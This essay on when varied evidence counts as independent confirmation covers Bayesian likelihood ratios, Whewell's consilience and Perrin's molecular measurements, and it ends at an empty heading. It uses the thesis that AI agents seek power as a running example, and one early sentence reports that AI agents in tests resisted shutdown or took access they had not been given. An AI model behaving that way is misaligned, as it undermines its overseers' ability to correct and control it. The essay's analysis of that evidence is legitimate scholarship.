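# When varied evidence counts as independent confirmation

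## How evidence supports a hypothesis, and when it counts only once

Independent confirmation is the support that a hypothesis gets from several pieces of evidence that do not just repeat one another. Scientists, courts and historians regularly rely on it, and philosophers have tried since the nineteenth century to work out what it requires. This is difficult because repeated evidence can look a lot like new evidence.

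One current example is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek power. People who believe it cite evidence from organisms, firms, theorems and AI agents. Do these count as four independent reasons to believe the claim, or as only one?

Behind the claim is a thesis called instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, starts from the difference between final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it has because they help with something else. According to the thesis, there are some instrumental goals such that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and many situations, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include survival, better technology and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue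 power by default?*, treats most of these as forms of power: an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources and information add to the power it has. (There are stronger and weaker versions of the thesis, which matter later.)

Some of the evidence comes from animals, which defend territory and store food, and from people, who, as Bostrom observes, usually seek far more than they need to live on. Firms that sell very different things nearly all try to stay in business and build up capital. Several researchers have proved theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, most goals give an idealised agent reason to gain or keep power, though Tarsney thinks the assumptions are specific enough to limit how much the theorems support the hypothesis. In some tests, AI agents have resisted being shut down or taken access they had not been given.

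The four examples may not count as four independent pieces of evidence. Bostrom attributes much human accumulation to the pursuit of status, mates and friends, and points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of the things evolved creatures care about. If animals hoard because they descend from hoarders, a thousand hoarding species may be closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. Working out how much closer requires some probability theory.

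### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a hypothesis H as a probability. Often it is handier to use odds, which are the probability of H divided by the probability that H is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), for instance, a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12. The odds before a piece of evidence comes in are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. Bayes' theorem connects them:

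posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. The evidence supports H if the ratio is above 1, counts against H if it is below 1, and does neither if it is exactly 1. So even evidence that fits H perfectly gives it no support if that evidence was just as likely with H false.

Suppose a reader gives a rumour that a ferry company has gone bankrupt odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then the *Herald* reports the bankruptcy. Suppose its reporter would do this 60% of the time if the rumour were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

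The same calculation can be done with whole numbers. Suppose there are 500 such rumours and 100 are true. The reporter confirms 60 of the true ones and 80 of the 400 false ones. The *Herald* therefore prints 140 rumours, of which 60, or 43% again, are true. The report is decent evidence, but the rumour is still more likely false than true because so many of the rumours were false to begin with.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

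Now the *Courier* reports the bankruptcy too. Its reporter has the same record of accuracy and has never spoken to anyone at the *Herald*. She reports 36 of the 60 true rumours (60%) and 16 of the 80 false ones (20%). That leaves 52 rumours in both papers, 36 of them true, so the reader's probability is now 69%. The same calculation in odds is 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4.

This multiplication needs a condition. Call the *Herald* report E1 and the *Courier* report E2. The probability of getting both, if H is true, is

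P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1)

where the upright bar means "given". The same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one line by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the pair, and it comes out as the ratio for E1 times the ratio for E2 *as it stands for someone who already knows E1*. Only if E1 makes no difference to the probability of E2, both when H is true and when H is false, can one put in the plain ratio for E2. That is conditional independence: once it is settled whether H is true, learning one item does not change the probability of the other. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that if two items each support H and are independent in both of these ways, the pair supports H more than either item does alone.

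We have to check for independence when H is false as well as when H is true. Suppose the two reporters work separately on true stories, but every false story comes from a single hoaxer who fools both papers. The papers then both report 36 true rumours and all 80 false ones. A reader who sees both reports should give the rumour a probability of 36/116, or 31%. This is *lower* than after the *Herald* alone, because agreement between the papers is now evidence of the hoax.

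Stegenga and Menon make the same point with a murder mystery. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects 60% are blond, against 40% of the others, and the same percentages have type A blood. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40% of the others, so both clues together lower the probability to a third. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, and they don't suggest that science is full of such cases. Still, testing hair and testing blood involve quite separate tools, and this didn't ensure that the two clues together would support the hypothesis that each supports alone. That is one reason why philosophers disagree about what "independent" ought to mean.

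### Common causes and screening off

Reports from independent reporters are still correlated. The *Courier* confirms 28% of the 500 rumours, but 37% (52 out of 140) of those the *Herald* has already confirmed. This is because both reporters are responding to the real state of the company.

Hans Reichenbach turned this kind of observation into a general principle in a 1956 book. If two events occur together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is taken into account. Reichenbach called this screening off. A fact screens off one event from another if someone who knows the fact can learn nothing more about one event from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer. Storms often follow a fall in the mercury,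 because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury, since the storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken and the mercury doesn't move.

Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose two leads eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each lead falls ill 80% of the time after bad food and 10% of the time otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 3% if their illnesses were unrelated. Someone who hears that the leading lady is ill should raise the probability that the leading man is ill from 17% to about 43%. Someone who already knows that the food was bad should put that probability at 80%, whether or not the leading lady is ill.

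Whether the principle holds everywhere is disputed, and quantum mechanics is the best-known problem for it. We can weigh evidence without the general principle by asking whether the truth or falsity of H screens off one item of evidence from another.

### Reading a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram for answering that sort of question. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. The arrows never form a loop. Two variables are independent, given what one already knows, if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction.

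Along a chain (A → C → B) or a fork (A ← C → B), knowing C blocks the path. Where two arrows meet head to head (A → C ← B), C is a collider, and the path is blocked until someone learns about C or about something further down the arrows from C. In a medical example from Stegenga and Menon, two drugs each help a patient to survive, but together they form a lethal toxin. If doctors prescribe the drugs independently, learning that a patient took one doesn't change the probability that the patient took the other. Once the patient is known to have died, it raises that probability, because the toxin is now a likely explanation.

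The two reporters make a fork:

*Herald* report ← bankruptcy → *Courier* report

The only path between the two pieces of evidence goes through the hypothesis, so knowing whether the company is bankrupt blocks that path. The diagram therefore shows that the two are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, which is why the reader could go from 43% to 69%.

Suppose instead that the reader, after the first report, goes out and buys a second copy of the *Herald*:

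bankruptcy → *Herald* story → first copy
bankruptcy → *Herald* story → second copy

Both copies contain the same story, so they remain dependent even once we know whether the company is bankrupt. Anyone who has read one copy knows what the other contains, so the probability of finding the report there is 1 whether or not the company is bankrupt. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reader's probability of bankruptcy stays at 43%, however many more copies they read.

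The example of the extra copies comes from section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which discusses memory. Someone who is unsure of a train's departure time tries to check it by calling up a mental image of the time-table. The central point, according to *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, is that justification has to appeal to something independent, so the image cannot confirm the memory if nobody can test it for correctness.

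Most scientific evidence is more independent than two copies but less independent than two reporters. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another, including its chemical composition, molecular weight and absorption of ultraviolet light. But they had isolated and purified the substance in the same way for all six. Critics replied that the tests of the day could have missed up to 5% protein in the sample, and that this protein might be causing the transformation. In a network, "the sample is pure" would have an arrow to each of the six results, so there would be paths between the results that don't pass through the hypothesis.

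Stegenga and Menon call this an inferential bottleneck. A hypothesis can still be true despite a bottleneck, and biologists now accept that the substance was DNA. Shared assumptions are a problem only when they might be wrong. If two instruments both depend on wave optics, an error in wave optics is very unlikely to explain their agreement, because the theory is almost certainly correct, so one can leave it out of the diagram.

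### Three questions to keep apart

"Is this evidence for H?" can mean at least three things, and the newspaper case gives them different answers.

It can mean "Does this item support H at all?" On the most common Bayesian view, an item supports H if it raises the probability of H, that is, if its likelihood ratio is above 1. Any copy of the *Herald* supports H in this sense for a reader who has not yet seen one.

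It can also mean asking whether the item adds anything to what is already known. To answer that, we recalculate the ratio taking the earlier evidence as given, and the second copy fails the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains that if we measure support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the support from two items together equals the support from one plus the support from the other given the first. An item that is conditionally independent of the earlier evidence therefore contributes as much as it would have alone, while a duplicate contributes zero.

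*Evidence and counterexample to positive relevance* discusses a case of Peter Achinstein's, in which the *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns all but one of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery. A reader who fully believes the report gives Clinton a 999 in 1,000 chance of winning, and keeps that figure when a Washington paper then carries the same report. Achinstein would still call the second report evidence, even though it leaves the probability unchanged. That seems a reasonable use of the word, but it concerns whether a single item counts as evidence, and the second report still doesn't raise the reader's confidence.

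Finally, "how much the whole body of evidence supports H" is also ambiguous. It can mean how far the evidence moves the probability of H or where that probability ends up. A positive test for a very rare disease may raise the probability of the disease a good deal and still leave it low. The two independent reporters have a combined likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability of a rumour from 20% to 69%. The same ratio would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to just under 1%.

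With instrumental convergence, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether additional evidence adds support. Someone who had heard no other evidence might well become more confident in the thesis on learning how widely animals compete for resources. Whether the behaviour of firms should raise that confidence further depends on what links firms to animals, apart from the truth of the thesis. There is at least one obvious link, since people run firms and people are animals.

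## Whewell's consilience of inductions

William Whewell (1794–1866), a Cambridge polymath, argued that evidence of a new kind supports a theory far more strongly than further evidence of the same kind. He thought the most impressive case was a "consilience", or jumping together, of inductions, in which a theory devised to explain one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class. He set out this view in 1840 and was still defending it in 1858, mostly with examples from astronomy and optics.

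### What Whewell meant by an induction

In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), Whewell argued that the hard part of induction is thinking of the idea that connects the facts. People often use "induction" for generalising from a sample: Mercury, Venus and Mars move in ellipses, so presumably all the planets do. Whewell objected that this leaves out how anyone thought of the ellipse. Tycho Brahe already had the observations of Mars that Johannes Kepler used, and Kepler rejected many combinations of circles before he found that an ellipse would fit the observations. Whewell compared the facts to pearls, which won't hang together until someone provides a string.

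Whewell called an idea that ties facts together a "conception", and the act of tying them together "colligation". *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1847) uses Kepler's third law as an example. The planets' distances from the Sun and the times they take to orbit it are two separate lists of numbers until someone thinks of cubing the distances and squaring the times. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of 5.20 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141.

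In *Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics*, the philosopher Malcolm Forster (1988) uses Whewell's research on tides to split an induction into three steps. The investigator first picks a variable that might matter, such as the angle between the Moon and the Sun as seen from the Earth. The investigator then chooses a formula, in this case a wave with two peaks each lunar month, and finally uses the data to set its coefficients, the numbers in the formula, such as the height of the wave. Almost no single tide falls exactly on the curve, because wind and many other factors disturb it. For London, John Lubbock averaged more than 13,000 observations from nineteen years.

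Laura Snyder argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* that Whewell thought discoverers reach a conception through a series of inferences. On her reading, he denied that later tests could verify a hypothesis that nobody had inferred from facts. Many twentieth-century readers took his phrase "happy guesses" to mean that scientists may invent a hypothesis however they like so long as they test it afterwards, which Snyder considers a misreading. If she is right, a theory already has some evidence behind it before anyone tests it on a second class of facts.

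### Four tests of a hypothesis

Forster (2004), in *Consilience*, identifies four tests of a hypothesis in Whewell's work. The hypothesis should fit the facts used to form it, predict further facts of the same kind, and explain facts of a different kind (consilience). It should also become simpler and more unified as it is extended to new facts.

Whewell did not think the first two were enough. Ancient astronomers explained the motions of the planets by epicycles, circles whose centres move round other circles, and they predicted eclipses successfully. Chemists who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston could predict the results of many reactions. Both theories were false. Whewell concluded that such successful predictions show that a theory contains a good deal of truth, but he allowed that it could still be badly wrong about what the world is made of.

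For consilience, a theory must exactly account for "cases of a kind different from those which were contemplated in the formation" of the theory, without being adjusted for the purpose. If a theory T was framed to explain facts of class A, there is a consilience when T also yields the laws of a different class B, which played no part in framing T.

Neither a thousand more positions of Mars nor a correct prediction of where Mars will be next year would be a consilience for Kepler's ellipse. The facts in class B don't have to be new, though. Astronomers had known some of Whewell's best examples for centuries.

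Many readers now know the word "consilience" from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who hoped in his 1998 book *Consilience* to join the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities into one body of explanation. Whewell used the word for something that happens to a particular theory and counts as evidence for it. A person could accept everything Whewell said about gravity and still doubt that economics will ever be joined to biology.

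Whewell thought consilience was such good evidence because it would take extraordinary luck for a false theory, fitted to one class of facts, to match a different class exactly. According to Coko's *Hypothesis and Consilience*, many nineteenth-century writers argued this way, including the astronomer John Herschel.

The test of growing simplicity is almost the same as the test of consilience, as Whewell said, because a theory that already explains new facts needs no added assumptions. When chemists began to weigh the products of burning, some defenders of phlogiston had to assume that it had negative weight, and Whewell took the need for this assumption as a sign that the theory was false.

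### From the planets to the precession of the equinoxes

Newton's theory of gravitation was Whewell's main example. To keep the algebra short, suppose that a planet moves round the Sun in a circle of radius r and takes a time T to do so. Its acceleration towards the Sun is then

4π²r / T²

Kepler's third law makes T² proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². The Sun's pull must therefore weaken as the square of the distance. Such an attraction also yields Kepler's other two laws, that planets move in ellipses and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Until then nobody had seen any connection between the three laws.

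Newton also had to explain small irregularities in the Moon's motion, which required the Sun to pull on the Moon as well as on the Earth. By then the theory was that all bodies attract one another with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. None of the evidence for it concerned the direction of the Earth's axis.

Earth's axis slowly swings round, like the axis of a leaning top, about once every 26,000 years. As a result, the Sun's position among the stars at the equinoxes shifts by about 50 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Greek astronomers had noticed this shift, called the precession of the equinoxes, by the second century BC.

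Gravitation explains the precession of the equinoxes. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, which is tilted relative to the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Sun and the Moon each pull a little harder on the near side of the bulge than on the far side, which tends to twist the equator into line with them. Because the Earth is spinning, the twist moves its axis sideways instead of straightening it, so the axis traces out a cone.

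This explanation needs some auxiliary assumptions (assumptions outside the theory itself), such as the size of the bulge, but it doesn't need a new force or a change in the law. Newton's own calculation of the rate was faulty, and Jean d'Alembert published the first sound one in 1749. D'Alembert corrected the mechanics of spinning bodies and left the law of attraction unchanged.

Snyder emphasizes that the same cause turned up repeatedly in this case. Newton inferred from the motions of Jupiter's moons that a force pulls them towards Jupiter and weakens as the square of the distance. He separately inferred from the motions of the planets that a force of the same form pulls them towards the Sun. Orbits, tides and falling stones had looked like different kinds of event, but they turned out to be one kind, the effects of gravity. On this reading, consilience is evidence that several kinds of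 event share a cause, which is a stronger claim than that one formula happens to cover them all.

### From polarisation to double refraction

Whewell's other main example is the theory that light consists of waves. Its rival was the emission theory, on which light consists of particles that shining bodies emit. The wave theory's early successes included explaining the fringes at the edges of shadows and the colours of thin films. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from each, and the two results nearly agreed.

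Polarisation was harder for the wave theory to explain. Some light behaves as if it had sides, so how it passes through a crystal depends on which way the crystal is turned. A wave that vibrates along its direction of travel, as sound does, has no sides, but a transverse wave, which vibrates across that direction, does. The wave theory had so far left the direction of vibration open. Its supporters now took light waves to be transverse in order to fit polarisation, so this fit was not yet a consilience.

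The consilience came with double refraction. A calcite crystal splits a ray of light in two, so a line of print looks double through it. If the crystal responds more stiffly to vibrations in some directions than in others, transverse waves that vibrate in different directions will travel through it at different speeds and bend by different amounts. The ray will then split into two rays polarised at right angles to each other, as observed.

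Elsewhere Whewell tells this the other way round. Christiaan Huygens had supposed that light spreads through calcite in waves shaped like a flattened sphere, to explain the directions of the two rays. Augustin Fresnel modified this idea to get the directions right and found that it also gave the rays' polarisation. The two accounts disagree about which class of facts shaped the theory, but in both, scientists used one class to fix the assumption, which then explained the other without further changes.

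In the *History of the Inductive Sciences*, Whewell says that the wave theory of light explained all the later phenomena without a single new physical hypothesis. He is more careful in *Novum Organon Renovatum*, where he admits that the behaviour of light in quartz seems to need a new assumption, and that the theory includes certain laws about the elasticity of crystals. The wave theory still does far better than the emission theory, whose supporters had to make a new addition for each problem, none of which helped with the next. They gave the particles periodic "fits" to explain thin films, complicated forces to explain shadow fringes, sides to explain polarisation, and further forces from the axes of the crystal to explain double refraction.

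### Has consilience ever favoured a false theory?

Whewell wrote that "no example can be pointed out, in the whole history of science", of a consilience supporting a hypothesis that later proved false. He concluded that a theory with this kind of support is certainly true.

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, was not persuaded by Whewell. He accepted Newton's law of attraction because Newton had shown that any other law would give the planets the wrong orbits. Nobody had similarly ruled out the alternatives to the ether, the invisible elastic substance whose vibrations were supposed to be light. The only evidence for the ether was that one could deduce many facts about light from it. Mill pointed out that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both account for the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand more that nobody has the experience to imagine. In terms of the likelihood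 ratio, he doubted that anyone could know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false.

Successful predictions did not impress Mill much either. The wave theory had predicted that two rays of light could meet and produce darkness, and experiments confirmed it. Mill replied that if light obeys many of the laws of vibrating fluids, we should not be surprised that it obeys one more. The inverse-square law holds for both gravity and the brightness of a lamp, but no one infers from this that gravity and light work by the same mechanism.

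Whewell compared a successful prediction to copying an inscription and correctly guessing the last few letters before anyone uncovers them. Mill answered that a wrong reading might predict the letters equally well if the writer had designed the whole inscription to have a double meaning. This is a fair reply about more letters of the same inscription, but it works less well against another of Whewell's comparisons, in which two people decipher different inscriptions and arrive at the same alphabet. A wrong alphabet that happened to fit one text would be unlikely to fit the other.

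Mill had a better argument from Whewell's own history of science. Whewell had reported that the followers of Descartes, who thought that whirlpools of fluid carry the planets round, kept modifying their theory until its results matched Newton's. Two rival theories therefore seem to have fit the same facts. But Mill conceded that the whirlpools never explained precession, and said only that neither side was trying to explain it at the time. I think this helps Whewell, because people who keep patching a theory will make it fit the facts they are considering, and the Cartesians were not considering precession.

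The fate of Whewell's two examples after his death is more damaging. Mercury's orbit turns slowly, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915 and replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. So Newton's theory, which had the most celebrated consilience of all, is strictly speaking false. It does follow from Einstein's theory as a very good approximation where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. One can therefore still defend Whewell's claim that consilience is a sign of approximate truth about the phenomena, but not the claim that it gives certainty or that Newton's theory had found the real cause.

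In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and after Einstein's work of 1905 physicists came to do without it. Light waves are transverse and have the lengths Young calculated, but they are waves in electric and magnetic fields. Mill had come close to anticipating this. He had said that the wave theory's successes showed at most that light obeys some of the same laws as vibrations in a fluid, and he wondered whether a third theory might one day replace both the wave and particle theories.

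One can reply that the transverse waves explained the phenomena and the ether added nothing to the explanation. This reply has some merit, since deducing double refraction requires vibrations with a direction but doesn't obviously require a substance that vibrates. But the reply was much harder to make in 1858. Fresnel had reasoned about the elasticity of the ether, and Whewell listed it among the assumptions of the theory. A consilience can therefore be good evidence that some part of a theory is right without showing which part.

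### What exactly joins together?

Philosophers returned to consilience in the late 1960s, and at first they disagreed about what question it was meant to answer. Suppose a theory explains one confirmed law and also entails a second. Mary Hesse asked how much the theory's success with the first law should raise our confidence in the second before anyone has tested it. Larry Laudan, in 1971, took Whewell to be asking how much more we should believe the theory once observers confirm the second law too. Laudan was right about Whewell, but Hesse's question is the one that matters to someone who wants to rely on a theory in a new area, and a good answer to Laudan's question doesn't necessarily answer hers.

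Forster makes Whewell's idea more exact. On his account, the coefficients in a law measure a cause, and the law gains support when measurements from different phenomena agree. His example is the Moon and an apple. In Newton's theory, a body at distance r from the Earth's centre accelerates towards it at GM/r², where G is a constant and M is the Earth's mass. An apple at the surface, 6,371 km from the centre, accelerates at 9.8 m/s², so M is about 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg. The Moon is 384,400 km away and orbits in 27.3 days, so it accelerates at 0.0027 m/s², which again makes M about 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg.

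The two figures could easily have disagreed. If the Moon took 20 days to orbit at the same distance, the Earth's mass calculated from the Moon's motion would be nearly twice as large, while the mass calculated from the apple's fall would not change. Forster adds that unity alone is not enough for consilience. "Everything is equal to everything else" is a very unified theory, but it doesn't connect any two measurements.

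The mass of the Earth means the same thing in both calculations. Menachem Fisch, in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985), considers cases in which concepts have to change before the facts can be united. Sometimes the change is in one of the lower-level laws the theory is meant to explain. In other cases, people extend the theory's own concepts to cover the new facts. Fisch counts only this extension of the theory as genuine consilience, and argues that it gives the theory extraordinarily high support.

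Something like this stretching happens in Whewell's account of gravity. The attraction starts as a pull of the Sun on whole planets, and by the time he reaches precession it is a pull on each part of the Earth. That extension was harmless because the wider concept still had definite consequences that could have turned out wrong. Stretching would be worthless if, for example, somebody said that stones and prices both fall because they are "attracted" to a lower level. The word would cover two classes of fact, but we could learn nothing about a price by measuring a stone. So I accept Fisch's point only where the stretched concept still lets us infer something about one class of facts from the other.

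### What a claim of consilience has to show

Anyone who claims a consilience has to state the theory as it stood before it was applied to the second class of facts, and show that those facts didn't help shape it. Showing that the theory's inventor never mentioned them isn't enough. Precession was common knowledge among astronomers, but the case is convincing because we can reconstruct the argument for universal attraction without it. Anyone who called the evidence for instrumental convergence consilient would have to do the same for the evidence from organisms, firms, theorems and AI agents.

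The two classes must also differ in kind, but Whewell never gave a rule for deciding when they do, and Forster lists this as an open question. A reasonable test is whether someone without the theory could have predicted one class from the other. Before Newton, knowing the planets' orbits perfectly would not have helped anyone predict the motion of the Earth's axis. But an astronomer who knew the orbits of five planets could have guessed the shape of the sixth planet's orbit without a theory of gravity.

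The second class of facts must then follow from the theory as it stood. Extra assumptions are allowed if separate evidence supports them, as it does for the Earth's bulge, but not if their only support is that they give the right answer. The central concept must keep enough of its meaning for the facts in one class to constrain those in the other, ideally through a quantity that can be measured from either class.

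Even then, the evidence supports only what the two explanations have in common. For light, this was a transverse wave. A physicist in 1858 would have been right to ask whether something other than an ether could carry such a wave, even without an alternative to propose.

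## When separate measurements agree

Several measurements can together support a theory that none of them supports alone. The standard example comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin, who in 1913 listed thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number. This is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Scientists had argued throughout the nineteenth century about whether molecules exist. Coko explains in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories* that Perrin generally gets the credit for settling the argument.

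### Three of Perrin's thirteen methods

One method compared grains suspended in water with the molecules in air. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their own motion scatters them, and heavier molecules thin out faster. At 0 °C, the density of oxygen halves over a height of 5 km. Perrin prepared tiny, equal grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, and counted them at different heights in water under a microscope. If the number of grains halves over a twentieth of a millimetre, which is 100 million times less than 5 km, each grain should weigh 100 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the buoyancy of the water.

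Unlike molecules, the grains are large enough to weigh. In round numbers, if a grain had an effective mass of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ g, an oxygen molecule would have a mass of 5 × 10⁻²³ g, and 32 g of oxygen would contain 6.4 × 10²³ molecules. Perrin got 6.83 × 10²³ with this method.

A second method used radium, which emits helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the atoms by the electrical pulse each produced in a gas, and found that a gram of radium emits about 34 billion a second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Other experimenters collected the helium and found that a year's output filled about 39 cubic millimetres. At that density, the standard amount of any gas, which fills 22.4 litres, must contain about 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. A similar experiment with polonium gave 6.5 × 10²³.

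The third method started from the viscosity of gases. When one layer of gas slides over another, molecules cross between them and slow the faster layer. The size of this effect shows how far a molecule travels, on average, between collisions. That distance depends on the number of molecules and the square of their diameter. Small departures from the ordinary gas law show how much space the molecules take up, which depends on their number and the *cube* of their diameter. With two equations for two unknowns, Perrin solved for both and got 6.2 × 10²³ for N.

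The other methods used phenomena such as the blue of the sky, the light from a furnace and the electric charge on droplets. All thirteen results lay between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. No single result could have been strong evidence that molecules exist, because the molecular theory didn't predict a value for N.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought the agreement was what mattered. Stegenga and Menon quote him as writing that it "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms". The main alternative was that matter is continuous, or, as Perrin put it in his lecture in Nobel Prize's *Jean Baptiste Perrin*, "full" however closely one looks. If matter were continuous, there would be no molecules to count, and no obvious reason for measurements on radium and floating resin to give the same figure.

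### Van Fraassen's reply

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) objects that these procedures count as measurements of N only if one already assumes the theory. Someone who looks through the microscope at two heights has only counted grains. To infer a number of molecules from those counts, Perrin had to assume that a visible grain behaves like a very large molecule, which he admitted was a hypothesis.

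Van Fraassen reads Perrin's work differently. He holds that a good empirical theory must let us determine each of its quantities by measurement, and that different ways of measuring a quantity must give the same answer. The molecular theory had long failed to meet these requirements, and Perrin finally showed that it could. This gave physicists good reason to keep working with the theory, but van Fraassen finds it strange to treat Perrin's result as evidence that molecules are real. He also points out that Perrin pictured molecules as hard, elastic balls, which was known to be inadequate. If molecules were like that, heating a gas at constant pressure should take 1.67 times as much heat as heating it at constant volume, but experiments had given about 1.4.

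The calculations did assume the theory, but as van Fraassen himself says, this didn't guarantee that they would agree. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and could not reconcile the results with the hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. By 1836 he wanted to "erase the word 'atom' from science". If disagreement counts against a theory, agreement should count in its favour. But we should expect agreement equally whether there are molecules or observations merely come out *as if* there were, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

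### A model of agreement

Suppose two devices each report a whole number from 1 to k. Let H be the hypothesis that both correctly measure the same quantity. If H is false, their reports are independent of each other. Either way, each device is equally likely to report any of the k numbers.

Say the first device reports 7 (E1). The probability of this is 1/k whether H is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report gives no support to H. The same goes for a 7 from the second device (E2) taken alone. But for the two together,

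P(E1 and E2 | H) = 1/k

P(E1 and E2 | not H) = 1/k × 1/k = 1/k²

The second device is certain to report the same result as the first if H is true, but does so only by chance, with probability 1/k, if H is false. Agreement between them therefore has a likelihood ratio of k in favor of H.

With ten possible values the ratio is 10, which would raise a probability from 20% to 71%. With a yes-or-no question the ratio is 2, which would raise it from 20% to only 33%. Errors lower the ratio. If each device works properly 80% of the time and otherwise gives a random value, the ratio falls from 10 to about 6.8 for ten values, and from 2 to about 1.6 for two.

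It also matters how surprising the shared answer is. Suppose each device has a 90% chance of answering "yes" whether or not H is true. Then agreement on "yes" has a ratio of only 1.1, while agreement on "no" has a ratio of 10.

So it was important that Perrin's methods gave numbers. If thirteen methods had shown only that molecules are "very small", their agreement would have been much less impressive. Similarly, the match between animals and firms adds little if it is only that both seek power, though each observation may still support some hypothesis by itself.

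We can roughly estimate how strong Perrin's evidence was by considering someone who thought beforehand that the results could fall anywhere within four powers of ten. The largest of the thirteen results is 1.25 times the smallest, and about 40 ranges of that width fit into four powers of ten. Agreement between two methods would therefore have a ratio of about 40. Each further method would multiply this by 40, so all thirteen would give 40¹², or more than 10¹⁹.

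Nobody should take such a huge number literally. If there was even a 1% chance that the results would have agreed because of something other than molecules, such as an error shared by all the methods, the ratio can't be more than 100. So after the first few agreements, a sceptic should worry less about luck and more about other reasons the results might match.

### Myrvold's account of unification

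In 2003 the philosopher Wayne Myrvold gave a general account of this kind of support. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, measures how strongly evidence E supports H by the logarithm of P(H | E)/P(H), that is, by how many times more probable the evidence makes the hypothesis. He measures how informative two items of evidence are about each other in the same way, by how many times more probable one becomes when we learn the other. It then follows from Bayes' theorem that

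support from E1 and E2 together = support from E1 + support from E2 + U

Here U is the degree to which H unifies the evidence. It equals how informative E1 and E2 are about each other if we assume H, minus how informative they are if we don't.

The two devices with ten possible values provide a check. Let the prior probability of H be 20%. Neither report supports H alone, so the first two terms are zero. If we assume H, learning that the first device says 7 raises the probability that the second does from 10% to 100%, a factor of 10. If we don't assume H, it raises it only to 28% (a 20% chance that the second device must say 7, plus an 80% chance that it does so one time in ten). That is a factor of 2.8. So

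U = log 10 − log 2.8 = log 3.57

This is the right answer, since 3.57 times 20% is 71%. All the support comes from unification.

Readers who prefer to measure support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio can compare how informative the reports are about each other if H is true with how informative they are if H is false. In the example, the difference is log 10 − log 1, or log 10, whatever the prior probability of H.

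One of Myrvold's examples is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to travel round the zodiac and appears to move backwards every 2.14 years. In a bare version of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, Mars can go round its epicycle, and the epicycle round the Earth, at any speeds, so knowing one figure doesn't help us estimate the other. According to Copernicus, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. In 2.14 years the Earth goes round the Sun 2.14 times and Mars 1.14 times, so the Earth gains one lap. We can therefore work out either figure from the other, and this is why the two together support Copernicus over the bare version of Ptolemy.

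Ptolemy's full system did link the two figures, through a rule that tied the motion of each planet to that of the Sun. Myrvold accepts that the evidence boosts this system as much as it boosts Copernicus's. But nothing in the bare system would lead anyone to expect the rule, so the full system should start with a much lower probability. An astronomer could still reasonably have preferred Ptolemy's system because of other evidence that the Earth stands still.

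### Does it matter why the evidence is connected?

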